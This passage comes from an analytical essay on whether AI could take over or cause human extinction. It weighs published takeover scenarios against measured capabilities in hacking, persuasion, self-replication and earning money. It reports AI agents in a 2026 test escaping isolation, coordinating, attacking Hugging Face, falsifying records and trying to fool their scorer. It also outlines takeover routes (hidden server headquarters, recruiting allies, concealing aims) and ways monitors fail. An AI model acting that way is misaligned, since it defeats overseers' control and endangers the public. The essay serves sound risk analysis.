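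Karnofsky also describes how so many copies might win. Companies run them for profit and gradually let them manage businesses, robots and perhaps weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait. Some then acquire a "headquarters" of servers and property that people can't easily shut down. Human allies might rent it for them in return for money or out of fear. Or the AIs might fake evidence of useful work while using a company's servers for their own purposes. From there they make money, build weapons and recruit more people, until AIs around the world join in.

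Most of these steps use methods people already use, such as bribery, hacking and renting servers. The weakest step is getting the headquarters. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge number of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the Internet. But people own the buildings that house an AI's servers and could cut off the electricity, which nobody on Earth could do to another planet.

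The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman relied on this difference in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman said that people could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". When Shapira raised the number to a billion minds at ten times human speed, Korman replied that bad things would happen before extinction and give people a chance to respond. He added that if a company couldn't stop its own AI, the president could order a drone strike. Shapira doubted that anyone has such a stop button. More minds might be better at hiding, but the outcome would depend at least as much on where the servers were and whether their owners still dared to switch them off.

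Running fewer AIs wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeover. Karnofsky argues that if computers able to run human-level AI were common, a single escaped copy could multiply on rented machines with the help of a few human allies. To an outsider, the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

He also assumes that the AIs all cooperate against people, which is easier to believe of copies of one model than of rival companies' products. He answers the suggestion that different AIs would keep each other in check by saying that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs join forces, which is true but only repeats the assumption.

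### Two stories that end in extinction

*AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) both tell a story in which an AI wipes out humanity. In *AI 2027*, researchers find evidence that their company's AI is working against them, and the news leaks. In the "race" ending, a committee lets the work continue because it fears that China will catch up. The AI designs a successor to serve its own goals, which wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. The American and Chinese governments rapidly build robot factories. Their AIs then secretly strike a bargain and persuade both countries to adopt a joint system, Consensus-1, as part of a peace treaty. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

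In the book, an AI called Sable hides its intentions from the company that made it and copies itself to outside servers. It gets money and human helpers online. It then causes an epidemic. People need Sable to develop treatments and need robots to replace lost workers, so they give it more computers and factories. Finally it becomes intelligent enough to invent molecular machines and no longer needs people.

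| Step | *AI 2027* | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping control | Designs a successor loyal to itself: partly unexplained | Copies itself to outside servers: known means |
| Getting resources | Governments and companies provide them: known means | Theft, paid work and human helpers: known means |
| Getting a workforce | Robot factories: known means, at unexplained speed | An epidemic makes people want robots: unexplained invention |
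| Killing people | Biological weapons, then drones: unexplained invention | Molecular machines: unexplained invention |

By the time Consensus-1 attacks, it already controls both countries' armies and factories. So the takeover in *AI 2027* doesn't need an unexplained weapon, although the extinction does. The weakest step in the takeover is that two rival governments hand over so much so quickly, even after a public warning. Sable needs the epidemic to get its factories, so even its takeover depends on a feat of biological design that nobody can explain. It would presumably have to get the design right with few experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a prediction, because they think a real superintelligence would find a better plan, so a sceptic still has to assess the argument from chess.

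Kokotajlo and colleagues meant *AI 2027* as a forecast, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path in the forecast, and says the happier "slowdown" ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, finds the story as vivid as a thriller but complains that it lacks a serious analysis of the alternatives. His complaint is about how likely the story is, not whether it is possible.

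The LessWrong version of *Thoughts on AI 2027* questions the forecast's emphasis on humanoid robots, since billions of "human-shaped things" that can follow instructions already exist. This makes takeover look easier, because an AI that could give people orders wouldn't have to wait for robots.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that defences would improve along with weapons. If technology advanced as fast as AI 2027 describes, people might have microscopic air filters in their noses and lungs, and medicine that could prepare their immune systems as soon as anyone discovered a new pathogen. Local factories could make much of this without global supply chains. These defences would be strong against a lone attacker, but in the race ending Consensus-1 would also design and run them. The objection therefore works only if people keep some very capable systems that aren't part of the plot.

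### Who would do the killing?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) was written for people who ask "But how?" It sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and gives a story for each. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. That September he announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose executive director is Andrew Critch, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

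- Nobody intends it. Robots take over most jobs, some countries give them legal rights, and they come to outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve. The story needs much better robots, but its weakest step is that people let this go on until they can no longer stop it.
- States intend it. Governments give huge drone fleets automatic orders to retaliate, and one incident sets off another until there is a world war. This needs little new technology. The weakest step is from a world war to the death of almost everyone.
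- Companies intend it. Robot makers become self-sufficient and fight their own governments, and one releases lethal pathogens after preparing a vaccine for its staff. The story relies on an unexplained biological weapon.
- Small groups intend it. People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every flaw. No known simulation is nearly accurate enough for that.
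- An AI intends it. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over the source code of a more general AI. It asks this AI to take over the Internet, and they win a war with the help of human supporters. Later they replace people with robots and use them as raw material.

The last of the five stories has both the most plausible and the least plausible steps. Critch and Tsimerman suppose that more than a few percent of people, but less than half, would side with the AIs because they wanted to ally with a rising power. Cortés found allies in much the same way. But the story describes the conquest of the Internet in one sentence, in which the general AI "complies with the request". This is a clear example of the genie that critics object to. Source code alone would not give the AI a working copy, because a model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers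 it learned in training.

Critch and Tsimerman correctly say that their five categories are exhaustive, since any killing is either intended by someone or not. But listing every possible culprit doesn't show that any of them could do it. Only the category covering an AI's own intentions is directly about B, because in the others people use AI against each other or give up control without resisting.

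### Disease, nanotechnology or waiting

In a late 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sorted most explanations of how an AI could kill everyone into three kinds.

One route is disease. An AI could use an automated laboratory or a willing human accomplice to make and release a biological weapon. Such laboratories and accomplices already exist, but Alexander simply assumes that a superintelligence could design the weapon. His main doubt is that the power stations would stop once everyone was dead, so the AI would "die" too. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could therefore use disease to cause human extinction, but this wouldn't amount to a takeover.

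Another route is nanotechnology, specifically molecular machines that copy themselves. An AI might use biology to make crude machines, which would make better ones, until they could keep the data centres running without people. Alexander thinks this is closer to the technology of the year 10,000 than of 2500, and that it may be physically impossible. But living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so the basic idea works.

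Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes a superintelligence as an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled resources such as labs and factories. At that rate, it would need about 80 years to reach the technology of the year 10,000. Alexander surely didn't mean the date literally, and the AI might keep speeding up. But if it needs labs and factories to invent nanotechnology, it must get its first ones some other way.

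The third kind of answer is that the AI waits. It behaves well, its developers release it, and companies and armies gradually replace people with machines. Robots build more robots until they outnumber people, and by then the AI can kill everyone however it likes. A starting stock of a million capable robots would have to double 13 times to pass eight billion. That would take under nine years if it doubled every eight months, or 26 years if every two years. Slower growth would give people more time to change course, but it wouldn't otherwise block this route, so Alexander leaves the date open, as "203X" or, for sceptics, "20X0".

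Waiting needs better robots but no mysterious weapon. Its weakest step is the assumption that people will keep handing over factories, armies and government work. Alexander asks whether people could bargain with some AIs against others, refuse to automate the military, or threaten to destroy the data centres from nuclear submarines. He also considers putting self-destruct switches on the robots, but replies that an AI might make a mathematical discovery that broke the codes protecting the switches. That reply relies on an unexplained invention, though this is the only route that could work without one.

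Alexander thinks critics are still arguing about the confined AI of the 2010s debates, when they should be asking what AI could do once it was everywhere. He is right that objections about missing data and slow experiments count for much less against an AI that waits until then. But intelligence would also contribute much less to that AI's victory. Alexander observes that dictators who control the army and the economy have never had trouble killing people, and those dictators were not superintelligent. In this scenario, the AI needs its intelligence mainly to become useful enough for people to put it in charge, and to hide its aims until they do.

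### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on national security, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, scattered and adaptable for AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove this using three scenarios.

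- Nuclear war would probably not be enough. Even if an AI set off every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and smoke would leave survivors.
- Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves. An AI would have to find and kill the survivors by other means.
- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate change to the climate, could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. Ordinary warming would not do it, because people could move towards the poles. An AI would need to release far more powerful greenhouse gases, and to make them on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

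ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. They thought extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about.

The study also identified four things an AI would need to do: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. An AI that lacked any one of these abilities would fail, but the team thought people might build a system with all four, even by accident. Intelligence alone might help with persuasion and secrecy, but an AI's control of physical systems and its ability to survive without people would depend at least partly on what people had already built and connected to it. The Sociable similarly reports that AI could cause considerable devastation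 if people gave it that goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

Most catastrophes fall short of extinction because there are so many people. By RAND's arithmetic, 8,000 people would be left even if only one in a million survived. But RAND considered only known kinds of threat, so its study can't rule out an unknown one. It also measured success by whether everyone died, so a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would count as a failure, even though the threat of one might be enough to make governments obey.

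### The logistics of 2030

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) examines the same question through the race ending of *AI 2027*. Shahin Kaveh is a physicist and science-fiction writer who has always assumed superintelligence is possible. He complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how an AI might come to have bad goals, but only "two or three vague paragraphs" to how it kills everyone. He thinks their writers treat the physical world as if it could be hacked like a computer. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated attack on every continent without being caught.

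The objection about materials is strong against the more extravagant parts of the story. Consensus-1 kills people because they get in the way as it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. At 200 watts per square metre, a million square kilometres of panels, about a tenth of the area of the United States, would have a capacity of 200,000 gigawatts. The world has recently installed roughly 600 gigawatts a year, so installing that much would take more than 300 years at that rate. If the rate doubled every year, it would take a little over eight years. To finish in about two and a half years, the rate would have to double every three months.

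Robots need much less material. A billion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes, less than half the weight of the vehicles the world makes in a year. The bottleneck would more likely be motors, bearings and chips, because car factories couldn't easily switch to making them. A very large robot workforce therefore looks very unlikely by 2030, but it would be physically possible a decade or two later. This makes Kaveh's "Probably Ever" much harder to defend than his "by 2030".

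*AI 2027* partly answers Kaveh's objection about secrecy. Governments pay for the factories and build them openly because each fears the other, so the AI has to hide only its final attack. By then it also does much of the monitoring for attacks. Kaveh's objection would be stronger against Sable, which has to act in secret while people still run everything.

### Why ruling people is easier than killing them

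RAND and Kaveh both give good reasons to doubt that AI will soon kill everyone, but neither shows that it couldn't take over. An AI that kept people working wouldn't need a billion robots, and it wouldn't have to find the last 8,000 survivors on remote islands. It could also threaten people with a weapon without testing whether the weapon worked on everyone.

An AI that wanted to survive would usually need something like a takeover before it could cause human extinction, because it would first need an economy that ran without human labour. The main exception is nanotechnology, which is the least explained of the proposed routes. An AI that didn't care about its survival could skip the takeover, but it would still face the difficulties RAND found with disease.

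The middle form of the magic-genie objection, that the proposed mechanisms don't work, therefore holds up fairly well against the claim that an AI will cause extinction within a few years, and against stories in which a lone AI on someone else's servers seizes the world with a virus or an engineered plague. It doesn't hold up against waiting as a route to takeover, since every step of that route extends something companies and governments already do. But this route gives only limited support to B, because the AI wins with resources that people chose to give it, and for much of the time they could still refuse.

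## Which of the abilities needed have been measured in AI systems?

If people didn't hand over control to an AI, it would have to gain control another way, such as by breaking into computers, persuading people, earning money or making a weapon. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of all of these, and on copying themselves to new computers. Two of the abilities RAND listed, controlling physical systems and surviving after society collapses, are much harder to test.

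### Breaking into networks

The best public measurements are of hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

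AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. This version was also the first to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. But even a real doubling would not have required a much better model. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the chance of success at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough. So although a long chain of steps makes a plan fragile, a fairly small gain in reliability at each step can take an AI from usually failing to usually succeeding.

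Both networks were easy targets because AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest results, from December 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. It took five months to build, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it." The run counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

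| Network | Results published | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
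| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Luck can't plausibly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve straight successes on the Zero Energy network. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate there is probably higher. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

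The models also had to do some research. AISI gave them only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Kelly's objection that discovery has to wait for experiments is weak here, because an experiment on a computer network can take seconds.

Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a setup error let them reach protected internal services directly, though still without passwords. However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guide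 might improve them.

The most important thing missing from these tests is an alert defender. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

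An outside evaluation supports his caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model's average success rate rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% at evasion. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. Many takeover routes involve evasion, so a lack of progress there would count against B if it continued. One comparison between two models is too little evidence that it will continue, and a model that evades detection about half the time can already cause trouble.

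AISI also gives models shorter hacking tasks and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't measure how much longer a task it could complete.

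These results show that an AI can carry out a long attack without a person directing it. They don't show that an AI could keep control of a network for months while its owners tried to remove it, which a takeover that depended on hacking would probably require. An AI that took over a company's network also wouldn't necessarily control the company, because staff could disconnect machines and go back to paper, although doing so might cause serious harm at a power company or hospital.

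### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with some safeguards off. It meant to keep the agents separate from one another and from the Internet. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Roughly 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

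OpenAI found that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

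The agents were good at organising work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of them. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Karnofsky's argument assumes that large numbers of AIs would cooperate against people, and this is some evidence that AIs can cooperate without anyone arranging it. However, these agents came from one company and had similar tasks, and their common interest was in cheating on the same test, which is very different from a common interest in ruling the world.

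Their judgement was worse than their hacking. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Within hours they found a way to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days on an elaborate attack on Hugging Face, which METR thinks was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they feared, and they could have cheated simply by handing in the answers.

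Human errors helped the agents a great deal. In May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the Internet. In late June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July OpenAI took the compromised system offline and fixed some flaws, but the managers responsible did not see why the messages mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents also used passwords and keys that people had carelessly left in public view.

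OpenAI didn't stop the attack and learned of it about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, and their activity then declined. Monitoring software that used AI detected the intrusion at Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company's staff closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, traced it to its agents the next day and began to contain them.

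AI helped both sides. Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff switched to a freely available model that they could run themselves.

Cegłowski thought an AI on a server would have to talk people into things, but these agents got out without persuading anybody. Pinker called an AI without human cooperation an "impotent brain in a vat", and OpenAI did not knowingly cooperate with this attack. So an AI can reach the outside world without people deliberately letting it. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, using its electricity and tools, so the attack doesn't show that an AI can do without human infrastructure.

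The incident also shows that an AI's access to a system can outlast the AI that gained it. Axios reports that on 19 July another internal model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator account. Switching off the original agents may therefore not be enough. But people regained control within days of noticing, and the agents mostly tried to hide what they did from the scorer rather than from everyone. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent records it examined. A determined conqueror might conceal much more, or might avoid attacking anything until it was ready.

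METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI's report is its own account of an embarrassing failure. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published its first account before it knew who was responsible, so there is evidence of the attack that doesn't depend on OpenAI.

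### Winning people over

Takeover stories often have an AI persuade people to help it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is some evidence against a possible objection from sceptics, that people are stubborn and the best human persuaders may already be near the limit of what words can do.

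This is good evidence that it is possible to be more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in short encounters. The donations matter because people who tell a researcher they have changed their minds may not act on it. But a donor risks only the money, while someone who helps an AI break the law could lose a job or go to prison, and may have weeks to reconsider.

An AI recruiting secret helpers would also risk being reported by people who refused. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would agree to help, and that one in 100 of those who refused would report the approach. The AI would have about a 1% chance of finding its first helper before being reported. If it became persuasive enough to triple the share who agreed, the chance would rise to about 3%. Choosing whom to approach would help much more. If the AI could identify a group in which one in ten would agree, and the same share of refusers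 reported it, its chance would be about 92%.

A threefold advantage with strangers is weak evidence about recruitment. A better test would be whether an AI can pick out people who are lonely, greedy or already sympathetic, and keep them loyal when friends and police try to change their minds. An AI with millions of regular users might know which ones to approach. It could also avoid the problem by hiring people for jobs that looked innocent, which requires money more than persuasion.

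The result weakens the view that nobody could be much more persuasive than a gifted human. It doesn't answer Patel's point about authority, since an AI that wins an argument with a voter still doesn't hold office. Rival AIs could also argue the other side, and the gains in persuasiveness might then cancel out, as they do between Grace's virtual prosecutors and defence lawyers.

### Work in a laboratory

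Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help beginners carry out biological laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the Internet alone or the Internet and mid-2025 AI models. The main outcome was completing a set of tasks that together resembled part of the work of a virus laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% in the Internet-only group.

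It would be easy to read this as proof that AI doesn't help. But those percentages are only 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. We can ask which true effects are compatible with such small numbers. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, and the uncertainty in its logarithm is roughly

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

A 95% confidence interval for the ratio therefore runs from about 0.22 to 2.8, which is consistent with AI having cut the novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this size would have had about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant difference.

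The result does rule out a large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025. If AI had enabled a fifth of the novices to succeed, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 1 in 4,000. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. This is consistent with a modest benefit, too small to get many people through the whole sequence.

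The trial supports those who say that a clear explanation can't replace hands-on practice. It is weak evidence about newer models, and almost no evidence about a trained biologist with AI help or an automated laboratory, which are the helpers Alexander has in mind. A takeover by disease would also require the AI to design something worse than known diseases, test it, produce and release it without being caught, and deal with the survivors. The trial didn't measure any of these steps, so it can't show that they are impossible.

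### Earning a living

Money would let an AI rent computers and hire people. In 2025, Anthropic ran a small test of whether an AI could earn it. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a while told people to pay into an account it had made up.

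In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the business mostly stopped losing money. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal then got a similar machine in their office and persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console. It ended more than $1,000 in the red. Like the weak Go player that beat KataGo, the journalists succeeded by finding tactics that the model handled badly rather than by being better at business.

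Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. However, the simulated customers try fewer unexpected things than journalists do.

A hostile AI might not need to earn very much at first. At $168 a run, $1,000 a week would pay for about six attacks like the one on Zero Energy, if the AI had a way to buy the computing. Theft might bring in more than a shop. But a takeover would need an income that continued despite frozen accounts, lawsuits and police enquiries, and somebody would have to own the business on paper. The shop trials tested none of that. They are evidence against the idea that an AI would become rich simply because it is clever, since a model that could program very well still struggled to sell drinks at a profit. But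 results improved between the two phases, so the trials are a poor guide to what later models will do.

### Copying itself

An AI that could copy itself to outside computers would be much harder to switch off. AISI's RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) tests the parts of this process separately: getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, running them on new machines and keeping the copy going. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model of early 2025 succeeded at more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups. It could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

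AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI cautions that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, because a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

If copying took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would succeed about 13% of the time. Whether the copies spread would then depend on how long each one survived. A copy that had time for five attempts before someone shut it down would make about 0.65 new copies on average, and the copies would soon die out. With time for ten attempts, it would make about 1.3, and the number of copies would grow. Defenders could stop the spread without catching every copy immediately, as long as copies made fewer than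 one new copy each, on average, before being shut down.

The models that solved Zero Energy came after these tests and would presumably be better at stealing weights from a protected network, but they would still need somewhere to run the weights. The largest models require expensive groups of chips, whose owners usually charge for access and monitor electricity use. A copy hidden in a data centre can be a serious problem, but it is still far from Karnofsky's "headquarters", which people can't easily shut down.

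### From one ability to another

A good result on one test is mainly evidence that the routes using that ability could work. Zero Energy is evidence that an AI could steal money or copy its own weights by hacking, but it gives little reason to think that molecular machines are possible, or that an AI could design one without experiments.

Alexander's general factor gives some reason to expect progress in untested abilities too. But progress can be uneven even within hacking. GPT-6 Astra became much better at finding flaws but barely better at avoiding detection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also much better at getting into its servers than at judging whether they needed to get in.

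Testing abilities separately can also mislead about what an AI can do with them together. A weakness in one area might not matter, since a model that hacks well may not need to earn money, and one that can hire people may not need to hack. But a plan may fail because one necessary ability is missing, however good the rest are. None of these tests required an AI to combine all its abilities against people who were trying to stop it.

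## Would people resist effectively, or hand over power themselves?

People trying to stop an AI would start with most of the advantages. They own the data centres and power stations, they have police forces, courts and armies, and nine states have nuclear weapons. They would also have AI systems of their own. So even an AI far more intelligent than any person might fail to conquer them, because it would have to defeat a whole society and its tools. But a society can also lose without a fight, if it gives AI systems so much of its work that it can no longer take the work back.

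### A human boss with AI engineers

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AIs. They wrote in 2022 that AI would surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but they expected the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage.

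Their reason is that extra skill at processing information helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because others can test the design before anyone builds it. Setting a firm's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can tell whether the strategy is good until the firm has followed it for years. The skill helps less as people plan further ahead because the result depends more on chance and on other people's choices.

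As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
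| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies and earned a third as much.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, although running a larger one presumably requires planning for more people and further ahead. Also, many very clever people don't want to run a company, and boards can choose only from those who do.

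A firm run entirely by AI wouldn't have to see far ahead to outcompete one with human managers. It could revise a decent plan every hour, while its competitor waited for a manager to make a decision.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train an AI to pursue long plans. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will reach the reward in 37% of attempts at a 100-step task, but in only about one in 23,000 at a 1,000-step task. GPT-6.2 Astra worked on its attacks on Zero Energy for about 15 hours at a time, so this obstacle now looks less serious for tasks that take hours, but nobody has shown that an AI can carry out a strategy over years.

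Katja Grace's list for AI Impacts describes more carefully what people with AI tools would lack. She writes that an AI making art in 2022 would have been much faster than a 2015 artist, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using the new image generators. She sees three advantages that an AI pursuing its own goal might still have over a person with equally good tools. First, there may be no equivalent tool, if training always produces a system with its own goals. Second, the AI would know the final goal at every step, whereas a tool is given only its own part of the job. Third, using a tool takes time. A person who is good at mental arithmetic can have the answer while someone else is still reaching for a calculator.

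If consulting a tool takes a minute, the delay hardly matters to someone with a day to make a decision, but someone who has to make a hundred decisions in an hour can't consult it about all of them. People with AI tools would therefore do best in slow contests, just as Leela's opponents did much better when they had hours to think. They would do worst against a fast attack on computer networks, unless they had already let their own AI systems respond without human approval.

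### Safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes ways to keep a capable system from becoming powerful. Engineers already use most of them for other machines. Under "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires, so an AI that schedules deliveries can't open payroll records. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when it crosses a limit, such as a maximum daily trading loss. Designers can also make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to watch more capable ones.

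They reject the idea that a person should approve everything an AI does. In most cases, they write, the person ends up approving decisions without really checking them, or the arrangement loses out to a cheaper, less safe one. Some arithmetic supports them. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, a company would need 42 full-time reviewers. A single reviewer could check 240 decisions a day. If those were picked at random and five of the 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would have only about an 11% chance of seeing any of the five.

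Using AI as the reviewer solves the problem of numbers, but AI reviewers may all miss the same attacks. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only about one attack in a thousand. But if they learned from similar data, they might all be unable to recognise the same 5% of attacks, and adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't catch those. Go programs built on different kinds of network shared a weakness in this way.

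Safeguards also work only if people respond to them, and OpenAI's staff failed to respond when an alarm went off before the attack on Hugging Face.

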